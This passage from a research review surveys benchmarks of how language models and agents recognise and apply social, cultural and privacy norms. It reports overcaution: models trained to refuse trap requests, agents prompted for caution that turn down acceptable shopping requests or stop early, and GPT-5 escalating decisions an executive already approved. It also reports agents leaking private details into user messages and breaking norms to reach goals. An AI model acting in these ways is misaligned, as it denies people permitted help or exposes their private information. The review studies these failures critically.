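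He and colleagues credit the survey data with teaching the model how people in different countries think. A simpler possible explanation is that a model trained only on long refusals may forget how to answer short questions, and the survey items all have short answers. The experiment doesn't include short questions on an unrelated subject, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

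The drop in violations probably overstates how much the models learned about applying norms. Every training answer to a trap opens with a refusal, and the judge accepts an explicit refusal as safe. The models may have learned to refuse whenever a request mentions a country and a custom. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so it can't show how often a trained model would refuse to help with the Saudi friend's card.

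### Rewriting the finished answer

Rakshit and colleagues left the model unchanged and edited its output. Their system compares the values in a finished reply with those the model stated for that scenario and lists the mismatches. One model then writes instructions for fixing them, and another rewrites the reply. The system keeps the new version if it matches the stated values at least as well as the old one.

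One round of rewriting GPT-4o's immediate advice raised its agreement with the model's stated values from 0.451 to 0.539, and a second round raised it to 0.577. Rewriting the reasoning instead, and then having the model write its advice from the corrected version, brought the reasoning closer to the stated values but barely changed the advice. Agreement went from 0.432 to 0.431 after one round and 0.444 after two.

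The same judge guides the rewriting and scores the result, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the replies to that judge's scoring. As a check, human annotators compared original and rewritten replies, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that better showed the stated values. Excluding ties, they chose the rewritten reply in 68% of comparisons after one round of rewriting and 65% after two. They did not judge which reply gave better advice, so a rewrite that works in a reason for every value on the list could win and still be less useful to the person asking.

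Each round also takes several extra model calls, and the method needs a target. For values, the model's own statement is the target, but setting a target for norms requires first working out which norms apply.

### Writing down the norms first

In NORMCRAFT, a separate norm writer puts the relevant norms in the prompt before the model answers. Most of the improvement did not depend on training the norm writer.

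Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to write the answers. When an untrained copy of the model first listed the relevant norms, the share of replies that mentioned the reference norm rose from 52.4% to 75.4%. General step-by-step reasoning by the same model, also in two stages, raised it only to 57.6%. The model could evidently produce many of these norms when asked for them, but it left them out when it answered directly or reasoned in general terms. This is consistent with a failure to recognize that a norm is relevant, and it suggests that reasoning helps more when the prompt directs it at norms.

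Other ways of supplying the knowledge did worse. Fine-tuning the answering model on good replies reached 58.8%. Searching the training data for similar norms and adding them to the prompt lowered the share slightly, to about 50%, probably because the search often found norms that did not apply.

The trained norm writer also improved all 14 answering models that Zhang and colleagues tried on these queries, by 13.5 to 36.4 percentage points, and the smallest models gained most. The trained writer's advantage over an untrained one is less certain. In a sample that human annotators scored, 75% of replies mentioned the norm when the writer was an untrained model that had seen three examples, compared with 73% for the trained writer.

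The gains also depend on the requests. On a second set of questions, where 81.3% of the direct answers already mentioned a relevant norm, adding norms from the untrained copy of Qwen3.5-4B lowered the share to 69.8%. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted a failed attempt to write norms as zero on that set.

Besides the extra model call, the main drawback is that nothing catches the norm writer's errors. Its output includes no measure of confidence, and the system cannot resolve conflicts between norms. The CultureLens experiments showed that small models often adopt a false norm in the prompt, so a wrong entry could easily end up in the advice. Zhang and colleagues also warn that written norms can make a country seem uniform or a common practice seem obligatory. They recommend letting users dispute a norm and decline advice based on it.

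## Norms during tasks: messages, web searches and household planning

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions through tools or in a simulated world, such as searching a shop, sending an email or fetching a ball from another room. Norms are harder to follow during these tasks than in a conversation about etiquette, because the user states a goal but doesn't mention the norm. The detail that makes the norm relevant may be one line in a calendar or one object in a picture. Developers also tend to score agents on whether they reach the goal, so an agent can get full marks for finding the ball even if it entered somebody's bedroom without permission.

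A test of whether an agent applies a norm needs a task that the agent can complete with or without breaking the norm, and separate scores for completing the task and following the norm.

### Privacy as a flow of information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PrivacyLens*, measured how often agents leak private information in messages they write for a user. Nobody in these scenarios is trying to trick the agent. The researchers rely on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, on which privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting. They describe each flow of information by five elements. In one case, a user called John is thinking of leaving his job:

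| Element | John's case |
|---|---|
| What the information is | He is talking to a few companies about switching jobs |
| Whom it is about | John |
| Who sends it | John |
| Who receives it | His manager |
| On what terms | By email |

Changing one element can make the flow acceptable. For example, John might be happy for a friend to know about the job search. The source also matters. The agent could mention the job search to the manager if it had come up in a meeting the manager attended.

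Shao and colleagues collected 493 flows of information that violate a privacy norm, drawing on American privacy regulations, research on vulnerable groups and suggestions from crowd workers. At least two of three annotators had to agree that each flow was sensitive. GPT-4 expanded each flow into a short story, which could not include words such as "private" or "confidential". A GPT-4 agent then used simulated tools, including email, a calendar and a notebook, to work on a user's request, while another copy of GPT-4 made up what the tools returned. The researchers removed the last action, in which the agent sent the message, from the record of this work. Each tested model read the remaining record and wrote the message itself.

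In John's case, the agent has to help him write an email to his manager, and his calendar includes lunch with a recruiter. If the email is about how he spent his week, an agent that lists everything in the calendar would tell the manager about the recruiter. The agent can do what John asked without breaking the norm by reporting his work and leaving out the lunch.

The direct question about the same record is whether it is acceptable to send this information to this recipient, and the right answer is always "no". To score the messages, a small open model, Mistral 7B, listed the sensitive details in each record, and the researchers checked its lists. Mistral then judged whether a reader could infer any of those details from the message, and a single detail counted as a leak. In a sample of 153 judgements, Mistral agreed with the majority of human annotators 92% of the time.

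### Correct answers and leaked details

The models are now old, but the difference between their answers and their messages was large. The reminder in the table is an instruction to protect privacy:

| Model | Correct answers | Leaks | Correct answers with a reminder | Leaks with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.6% | 26.4% | 99.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 99.8% | 38.3% | 100% | 37.3% |
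| Llama 3 70B | 94.3% | 36.5% | 98.6% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.4% | 21.3% | 71.8% | 20.5% |

Because the questions and the messages concern the same records, Claude 3 Sonnet must have both answered correctly and leaked information in at least 38% of cases (99.8 + 38.3 − 100). Llama 3 8B gave the most wrong answers of these four models but leaked the least, partly because it was less useful. Some of its messages postponed sharing the information or referred the recipient to the user's own notes.

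The scores on the direct questions may exaggerate what the models knew. PrivacyLens includes no acceptable flows, such as the one from the meeting, so a model that answered "no" to every question would score 100%. The leakage rates do not estimate everyday behaviour, because Shao and colleagues designed the records to elicit leaks from an agent.

The reminder made the stronger models more likely to mention privacy in the reasoning they wrote before acting, but it barely changed how often they leaked private information. A model that discusses privacy and then leaks anyway has identified a relevant norm, so it must have failed to apply the norm to the particular detail, weigh it against the request, or follow it when writing the message.

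Later OpenAI models did no better than GPT-4. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports leaks on the same test in 33.1% of cases for GPT-4o and 29.4% for GPT-4.5. A safeguard called PrivacyChecker cut these rates to 8.3% and 9.6%. The messages' helpfulness, scored from 0 to 3, fell slightly, from 2.69 to 2.45 for GPT-4o and from 2.64 to 2.57 for GPT-4.5.

In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could identify almost perfectly whether sharing a piece of information was appropriate. But Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 scenarios and behaved correctly in the other 57.5%. The scenarios are balanced, presumably between cases where the model should share and cases where it should refuse, so always sharing would be correct about half the time. The classifier's success shows that the models' internal activity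 contains information about whether sharing is appropriate, but not that the models use it when they write a reply.

### Leaks by agents in 2026

Frontier agents still leak, some much more often than others. *Capable but Careless* (2026) covers fifteen computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software on a screen. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most tasks and leaked in 98.3% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14.0%, the lowest rate among the agents that completed more than three quarters of their tasks.

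Refusals can make an agent look more careful than it is. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it attempted (18.8 / 58.1). Claude Opus 4.7 refused 1.7%, so its low leak rate reflects what it included in its work.

An agent can also avoid leaks by leaving out information the task needs. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) therefore counts leaks and omissions separately. GPT-5.5 had the lowest leak rate, 14.5%, with a prompt that stressed privacy, and 70.7% of its responses made neither mistake. The remaining 15% or so leaked nothing but left out something useful. The same kind of prompt made Claude Opus 4.7 leave out more information.

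The newest figures come from *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests models inside the software that developers use to run them as agents:

| Model | Software | Tasks completed | Leaks on the first run | Leaks over repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
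| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |

All four complete nearly every task, so the completion score is almost useless for judging privacy. The last column is cumulative, so it is more relevant to a user who gives an agent similar work every week. Leakage also depends on the software running the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked less in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own software.

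These rates are not comparable with those from PrivacyLens because the tasks differ. They also measure only behaviour, so they don't show how many of the leaks broke a norm that the model would have stated correctly if asked.

### Looking for a clock in China

Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, tested cultural norms in a similar way. In their benchmark, CASA, agents use simulated shopping sites and discussion forums to handle requests involving 17 countries. In 618 of the requests, the user asks for something that breaks a local norm, such as a gift of wine in Iran, or a clock with a loud tick for a friend in China who has just had a baby. (Iran prohibits alcohol, so the wine request tests knowledge of a law as well as a norm.) Another 607 requests follow the norm, such as one for a baby blanket instead of the clock. GPT-4o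 wrote the requests, and three native speakers from each country checked the norms.

A model judge, also GPT-4o, scores the replies on four measures:

- **Awareness coverage** is the share of norm-breaking requests for which the reply acknowledges the norm.
- **The educational rate** is the share of those aware replies that also guide the user towards something appropriate.
- **The helpfulness rate** is the share of acceptable requests that the agent deals with properly, without breaking a norm.
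- **The violation rate** comes from a separate set of 622 misleading web pages. It is the share from which the agent picks an unsuitable product or follows a bad comment.

Qiu and colleagues also gave the requests to the same models in an ordinary chat. The table shows awareness coverage in both settings:

| Model | Shopping, chat | Shopping, web | Forum, chat | Forum, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
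| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 7.9% | 57.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 22.0% | 5.4% | 46.9% | 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.1% | 12.2% | 51.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 9.3% | 40.8% | 5.0% |

Even in chat, the models mentioned the norm far more often for forum requests than for shopping, probably because forum requests can be direct questions about behaviour. For example, one user has seen a monk in Thailand and wonders whether it is okay to ask him for a selfie, while the shopper who wants a clock doesn't ask whether it is a suitable present.

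In the web environment, awareness on the forums fell to about 9% or less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents pull out the keywords they need for the task and lose the cultural detail. The format probably contributed too, because a web agent's reply is usually its next action, such as a search, which leaves little room for a comment about the gift. The prompt also contained two worked examples unrelated to norms and an instruction to give up only if a task was impossible.

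The researchers changed the prompt by replacing its examples with two culturally sensitive ones and telling the agent to treat a request that violates a norm as impossible. GPT-4's awareness rose sharply, to 32.2% for shopping and 53.4% for forums, higher than in the ordinary chat. The web environment therefore does not prevent a model from recognising these norms. But GPT-4's helpfulness on acceptable shopping requests fell from 91.1% to 71.6%, so some of the extra caution was probably misplaced.

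On the misleading pages, an agent might have to find a present for the new parent in a shop that sells only loud clocks. With the original prompt, GPT-4o chose an unsuitable item in 46.0% of shopping cases and relied on a bad comment in 57.4% of forum cases. Versions of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained on cultural knowledge often avoided violations in the shop by searching for an unhelpful phrase or stopping early, so a low violation rate is not always a good sign.

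These agents were poor at web tasks in general. GPT-4o completed only 9.6% of ordinary shopping and forum tasks, so its CASA scores are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The researchers compared the judge with people on only ten outcomes per measure, and the correlations for helpfulness and the educational rate were just 0.51.

### Errands in a simulated town

NormAct involves much more familiar norms. Zhao and colleagues built 550 scenes in a simulator, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The model sees a first-person picture and a second version with the objects numbered. It receives an ordinary goal, such as going to a bin on the other side of the road, and returns a list of actions. It can plan up to three times, with a new picture after each attempt. The picture contains what the model needs to infer the norm, such as a marked crossing in the road example. For every scene, the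 researchers verified a plan that reaches the goal and follows the norm.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7% and did both in 20.3%. In almost half the trials (779 of 1,650), the model reached the goal but broke the norm.

The scoring rules affect these figures. In one task, a hungry agent has to eat some bread, and the norm is to wash the bowl afterwards. None of the models washed it without a cue, but the scene ends when the model decides its task is complete, and many considerate people would wash the bowl later. The rule for respecting a friend's belongings is easier to satisfy, because an agent that picks nothing up passes. The models followed that norm in 56.0% of trials, but did so and reached the goal in only 34.0%.

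### Adding cues to the task

Zhao and colleagues repeated every scene with two kinds of cue. A category cue is a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules". A specific cue states the norm itself, such as using the crosswalk. Neither changes the picture, the goal or the available actions. The other tests include some of the same comparisons:

| Test and model | What the score counts | No cue | General reminder | Norm stated |
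|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAct, average of three models | Plans that follow the norm | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |
| PrivacyLens, GPT-4 | Messages without a leak | 73.6% | 75.5% | Not tested |
| CASA, GPT-4 on forums | Replies that acknowledge the norm | 6.0% | 12.2% | Not tested |
| SNIC, GPT-4.1 | Choices of the expected object | 59.6% | Not tested | 99.6% |

The reminder in CASA describes the agent as culturally and socially aware. Abrams and colleagues built SNIC, which tests norms like the one about the clean mug.

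The category cue in NormAct does not state the rule, so a model that complies because of the cue must have already known the rule. Much of the failure without a cue was therefore not due to ignorance. The models may have overlooked the norm, or noticed it and given it too little weight. The cue could correct either problem, since it also implies that the user cares about the norm. Stating the norm raised compliance by another 20 points. Some of this rise could reflect missing knowledge, but the norms are so common (waiting in a queue, returning a mop) that the models more likely failed to work out which rule the cue referred to.

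Even with the norm stated, the models broke it in 36% of trials. The effect also varied by task:

| Task | No cue | General reminder | Norm stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Giving way to another person | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Crossing the road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |

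The models very likely knew what a crosswalk is for, so road crossing probably remained difficult because the model had to find the crosswalk in the picture and plan a route over it. For other tasks, following the norm made the goal harder to achieve. When the prompt included an instruction not to interrupt people who were talking, a lost agent's compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which it both complied and asked for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%.

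The researchers had GPT-4o-mini assign a cause to each failure. Failures to infer the norm made up 47.3% of all trials without a cue, 32.8% with the reminder and 12.5% with the norm stated. Failures to balance the norm against the goal rose from 6.8% to 18.0% and then 21.9%. These labels are approximate. A researcher who could see GPT-4o-mini's labels checked a sample of 120 and agreed with 81% of them.

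### Facts about the scene and general rules

Zhao and colleagues tried further cues with Gemini 3 Pro alone:

| Cue | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved NormBank entries | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Norm suggested by a small trained model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Relevant facts about the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
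| Norm stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant facts worked almost as well as stating the norm, at least for compliance. Retrieving rules from NormBank, the collection of norms with conditions attached, hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that picking out relevant evidence is a bigger obstacle than access to general knowledge about norms. This fits the results for the reminder, but neither cue gives a clean comparison. The researchers did not check whether the retrieved entries were relevant, so retrieval may have found the wrong rules.

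The scene descriptions also include hints about the norms. The one for private rooms tells the model to consider whether it should enter although the bedroom door is open, which is close to stating the norm. Others are more neutral, such as the remark that a marked crossing is visible on the road. But even a description that mentions only the crossing selects it for the model from everything else in the picture.

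The small trained model does this selection automatically by writing a short cue based on the picture and the goal. The cue named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. When the small model saw only the goal, Gemini's compliance fell to 36.7%, and Gemini reached the goal in only 31.6% of scenes. The small model evidently wrote much better cues when it could see where the people and objects were.

### Which spatula?

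SNIC requires a single choice and no planning. In one scene, a person cooking says "hand me the spatula" to a robot that has one clean spatula and two dirty ones nearby. People cook with clean tools, so the person presumably wants the clean one. Abrams and colleagues generated 9,000 such scenes by varying the objects and settings in 51 originals. Some involve two norms, such as clearing up a hazard before dealing with dirty dishes.

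Twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the expected object about 44% of the time on average. When the prompt also listed all the norms, the average rose to 71%. With that list, two OpenAI models applied the norms almost perfectly: GPT-4.1 went from 59.6% to 99.6% and GPT-4o-mini from 51.4% to 93.6%. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached only 26.6%.

Abrams and colleagues take this as support for the view that models lack strong knowledge of implicit norms. Another possible explanation is that the models failed to notice that the norms applied. GPT-4.1, for example, may have known that cooks use clean spatulas but failed to connect this with the request. SNIC cannot separate the two explanations because the models never got a general reminder to consider norms without a list of them. A list both gives the model the norms and signals that they matter to the choice.

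Some of the answers counted as model errors are choices that people also make. The researchers tested 120 candidate scenes on 210 people, who could select several objects if the request was unclear. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in those scenes, people selected only the expected object in half of their responses. They selected it along with others in 34% and left it out in 16%. A model that disagrees with the answer key may therefore be reading the request in a way that many people would accept. A robot in a kitchen could also ask which spatula the cook wants, but the test does not allow questions.

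### Reasons to break a norm at work

A model can also follow a norm even when there is a good reason to make an exception. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) tests this with 1,200 workplace scenarios about hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. The prompt states both the business goal and the norm, so the model only has to weigh them against each other, without having to notice or recall either. It can follow the norm, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. The norms are mostly company policies, which are more formal than most social norms.

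There are 200 basic scenarios, each with five further versions that add a pressure to deviate. In one, a large client will cancel its contract unless the company adds a feature for it. The company's goal is long-term profit, but its policy is to build no custom features, out of fairness to other customers. The pressures are:

| Pressure | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|
| Goal alignment | The company already plans to build this feature, and starting now would bring the launch forward |
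| Risk aversion | The client threatens to campaign against the company |
| Emotional or ethical appeal | The client signed up when the company was struggling and now needs the feature to survive |
| Social or authoritative influence | An executive authorises an exception and accepts responsibility |
| Personal incentive | Keeping the client would earn the employee a bonus and almost certainly a promotion |

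Some of these reasons are better than others. If the executive has the authority to make exceptions, the policy may no longer apply. The employee's bonus doesn't affect whether an exception would be fair to other customers.

Seven crowd workers with job experience judged each scenario, making 8,400 decisions in all. Without pressure, they complied in 71.8% of cases and deviated in 10.9%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss complied about as often, but Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76% of cases. Pressure reduced people's compliance to between 42% and 52%. They deviated most, in 33.4% of cases, when an executive or colleagues encouraged them to.

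The personal incentive nearly doubled how often people deviated, to 20.1%. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated in only 0.6% to 4.0% of these cases. Even Gemma 3 and Qwen3 deviated less often with a bonus at stake than with no pressure. In one explanation, GPT-4.1 acknowledged the effect on the employee's incentives but wrote that breaking the norm would put the whole organisation at risk. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages self-serving behaviour.

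A model can deviate less without complying more, because it can also escalate, passing the decision to somebody else. GPT-5 avoided breaking the norm under pressure mainly by escalating, which it did in between 54% and 72% of cases, compared with 31.3% without pressure. If that range includes the personal incentive, GPT-5 complied in at most 46% of cases with that incentive, which is no more than people typically did under pressure.

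The researchers also compared how often models and people complied, deviated and escalated, on a scale where 1 means that the rates were identical. Averaged over the four kinds of work, GPT-5 scored 0.89 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.92 under the personal incentive. Both models were closer to people under this incentive than under any other pressure. Under social influence, they scored 0.79 and 0.84. The paper's claim that models diverge sharply from people over personal gain therefore holds for how often they deviate, but not for their choices as a whole.

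Responding as people do is not necessarily good. The crowd workers agreed so little about individual scenarios (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11) that Kawarada and colleagues did not define right answers. Refusing to break a policy for a bonus seems like better judgement than the crowd workers showed. Escalating a decision that an executive has already approved may be excessive, though it is more reasonable if the approval was private and the employee would otherwise take the blame. The crowd workers only imagined the bonus, and employees offered a real one might break the norm more often.

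## Norms that a group shows but never states

Most of the norms in these tests appear somewhere in a model's training text. Travel guides warn against giving clocks in China, and driving manuals explain what a crosswalk is for. But small groups also have norms that nobody has written down. Someone who joins an office chat may read other people's answers, or notice how they react to a long reply, and learn that people there answer factual questions in one line.

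If researchers invent a norm, or assign a familiar one to an invented group, a model cannot have memorised what that group expects. It has to infer this from what members do and how they react to violations. In Bicchieri's terms, the behaviour is evidence of the group's empirical expectations, and the reactions are evidence of its normative expectations. If everyone in an office wears trainers but nobody minds when a colleague wears leather shoes, wearing trainers is a habit rather than a norm.

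### A group chat with a hidden norm

*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) gives a model the transcript of a synthetic group chat and asks it to write one reply to the last message as a member of the group. The other members follow a norm that the prompt never states, and they show it in two or three of the 20 to 34 messages.

In one chat, a team of software engineers answers basic questions by saying where to find the answer. When Marcus asks for a command, Chloe names the file that lists it, and a question about the pass mark for an exam gets a similar response. In the last message, someone asks which category to use for claiming an education allowance. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the norm by replying that the HR wiki covers this, while Qwen2.5-72B broke it by naming a category. If the category was right, Qwen's reply would be the more helpful one in many workplaces.

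In another chat, students respond to bad exam results with practical questions, such as whether the person used the wrong discount factor, and never with sympathy. When Elena says her score was actually 45, not 72, Qwen fails by starting its reply with "That's rough". Other groups deflect praise, name a risk before agreeing to any plan, or respond to bad news with sarcastic enthusiasm.

To make sure that a model needed the transcript, the researchers gave each final message to Gemini 3 Pro Preview without the demonstrations and discarded the scenario if the reply followed the norm anyway. After further checks by hand, 38 scenarios remained. As with the trap requests in CulShield, this selection makes scores lower than they would be on a random sample of group norms, many of which are ordinary politeness. The selection is also imperfect because it relied on one model. In one of the remaining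 chats, the norm is to defend a friend who is attacked, and Qwen did so without any hint, but it might have done the same in any chat.

### Four prompts

Winiarek and colleagues tested eight models with four versions of the prompt:

- **No hint:** the model writes its next message as a member of the group.
- **Latest message:** the model should reply only to the final message and use the earlier chat to understand the situation.
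- **Local habits:** the model should also use the earlier chat to understand the tone, relationships and habits of the group.
- **Norm hint:** the prompt adds that the conversation may contain a repeated local pattern or norm.

Each model wrote three replies per scenario and passed if at least two followed the norm, according to a model judge (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The table leaves out the "latest message" prompt, which averaged 32.6%:

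| Model | No hint | Local habits | Norm hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 47.4% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 26.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.9% | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.1% | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 34.2% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 21.1% | 23.7% |
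| Average | 33.2% | 32.2% | 46.1% |

The last two prompts differ mainly in the sentence about a repeated pattern or norm. With that sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each passed 14 more of the 38 scenarios. The hint doesn't reveal what the norm is, so both models must have been able to work it out from the chat, but they often didn't do so without the hint. General reminders had a similar effect on some models planning household tasks.

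The other six models gained much less, and Mistral got worse. They may have failed to find the pattern, or found it without inferring that their own reply should follow it. During development, the researchers also tried a more explicit prompt, which told the model to find earlier messages like the last one and imitate the responses to them. Prompts of this kind could bring scores close to 100%, so the pattern is not hard for a model to copy when it is told to.

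With only 38 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. Even Gemini's gain over the prompt with no hint could plausibly be anything from 32 to 63 percentage points. The scores may also be slightly too low. When the researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, they disagreed with 15, and in 12 of these the judge had failed a reply they would have passed. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored its own replies as well as the other models', but the overall pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the replies.

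### When the group reacts

A model in these chats writes only one message, so it never sees how the group reacts. An earlier benchmark, *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), whose name is unrelated to NormBank's taxonomy, lets the chat continue. Gemini 3 Flash plays three or four members who know the hidden norm, follow it, and react if the tested model breaks it. The tested model can send a message, add an emoji or stay silent. Each of six models took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns.

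In each chat, the members react in one of six ways: they criticise the model directly, make an oblique remark, respond with disapproving emoji, change the subject, ignore the message, or mock it by imitating its style. Models in earlier tests predicted how people would react to somebody else's violation, but here a model has to recognise that a reaction is aimed at it.

Jacniacki and Bilski count a repair when the model apologises, takes the message back, changes its style or otherwise backs down within three turns. Models repaired their behaviour after 80.4% of direct criticisms and 61.4% of mocking imitations. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall repair rate at 84.3%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 71.9% for Gemma 3 27B to 57.6% for Mistral Medium 3.1. In one chat, Llama 3.3 70B kept posting long messages about a cabin trip to friends who preferred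 short answers, even though the judge counted four signs of disapproval.

The researchers suggest that models are less likely to recognise irony as criticism. Direct criticism also identifies the model's mistake and may include a correction, so the model has little left to infer. A model could also understand the mockery and play along, which would be a normal response among friends.

The repair rates depend heavily on the judge, which is also Gemini 3 Flash. In a sample chat where the norm is to answer factual questions in one line, Claude Opus 4.7 breaks the norm with a 15-word sentence. A colleague then says she will run some tests, which the judge labels as ignoring Claude's message. The judge counts Claude's next message as a repair, although it is longer than the one that broke the norm. This exchange shows no clear disapproval or correction. The study has no comparison chats in which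 nobody reacted, so some of the repairs may be ordinary variation in what a model writes. Criticism and mockery are also hard to compare, because the judge found the reaction had the assigned form in only 71.6% of the chats with a violation.

Jacniacki and Bilski also tested whether models learn from watching the group. For each chat in which a model broke the norm, they counted how many times the other members had demonstrated it before the first violation and calculated the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. If demonstrations help, this share should fall as the number of demonstrations rises. The rank correlation between the two was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7, −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the open models.

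This correlation is modest evidence that the two stronger models learned from the demonstrations. It could also arise without learning. When a norm already suits a model's usual style, the model is more likely to go longer before its first violation, so it sees more demonstrations, and it would also break the norm less often afterwards. But the same should be true of the open models, which showed no correlation, so style probably isn't the whole explanation.

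### Assistant habits that override the local norm

The 14 norms in SCENE form seven pairs of opposites, so a model that writes in the same style everywhere will satisfy one norm in a pair and break the other. The researchers report compliance for three pairs:

| Norm closer to the models' habits | Compliance | Opposite norm | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use informal address | 99.3% | Use formal address | 64.3% |
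| Reply in words | 97.1% | React with an emoji only | 82.6% |
| Give full answers | 91.3% | Give short answers | 81.7% |

All six models broke the norm of formal address more often than the norm of informal address, by 27 to 44 percentage points. The near-perfect score for informal address is poor evidence that they learned from the group, since they would probably have used first names anyway. Their behaviour under the formal norm is more informative. A model that relied only on the transcript should do about equally well on both norms, provided that both are equally easy to infer. The models instead tended to default to a casual, wordy style even when the rest of the group wrote differently.

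The norms in LoSoNA often conflict with the same style by forbidding sympathy, reassurance, hedging, enthusiasm or direct answers, which people usually like in an assistant. Tuning on human ratings is a likely source of these habits, but neither study compares models before and after tuning.

In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) found similar uniformity in Chinese conversations, where speakers often leave listeners to infer the relationship between them. The researchers varied the balance of power between the speakers, how emotional the user was, and who knew more about the subject. Several Chinese models changed their language substantially when the prompt stated these differences outright, but gave everyone much the same kind of reply when the differences were only implied. For instance, a model might answer an anxious trainee and an impatient director in the same even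 tone.

Tian and colleagues call this "social agnosia", which suggests that the models can't detect the differences. Their results also fit a model that detects a difference but doesn't usually act on it. A uniform reply doesn't necessarily break a norm either, since an even tone may be acceptable to both the trainee and the director. The comparison does show that the models can vary their language more than they do unprompted.

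Knowledge of social situations may not be the main obstacle in Chinese either. *NICE* (2026) reports that five frontier models outscored a group of people overall on 137 test items set in Chinese contexts, but the models were consistently weak in communication, including multi-turn conversations.

### Arbitrary norms in a simulated café

People may never have told a model that a certain group gives short answers, but short answers are still a familiar idea. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, used 50 norms that have no obvious purpose and that a model is very unlikely to have met before. The norms apply to agents moving around a grid that represents a café, a library or another public place. The table gives an example of each of the four types, with the share of test episodes in which two models completed the task and never broke the norm:

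| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Nobody may leave through the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Procedure | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% |
| Coordination | The queue goes one step right, then straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% |
| Allocation | Agents in orange leave by the left door, green by the bottom door, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% |

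The tested model controls a newcomer with two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The simulator allows moves that break the norm but puts a red cross on any agent that makes one. For 200 steps, the model chooses moves and writes down its guess at the norm. Its last guess then stays fixed while it attempts six new episodes, three in the café and three in a different place. The shortest route in these episodes breaks the norm, so the model is unlikely to comply by accident.

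Each goal earns 10 points and each violation costs 20. The prompt includes the rewards and penalties, so a model that knew the norm would have no reason to break it for the sake of the task. The main results were:

| | Goals reached | Task completed without a violation | The same, in a different place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
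| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 reached almost all of its goals but did so without breaking the norm in only 55.3% of episodes. The four smaller open models reached their goals without breaking the norm in at most 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was told the norm, so it had failed mostly because it hadn't worked out the norm.

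The human result shows only that people can solve these problems. Fifty people each attempted two norms from a set of 25, or about four attempts per norm. Li and colleagues report the best attempt for each norm, so a typical person may have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

### Inferring a norm or copying other people

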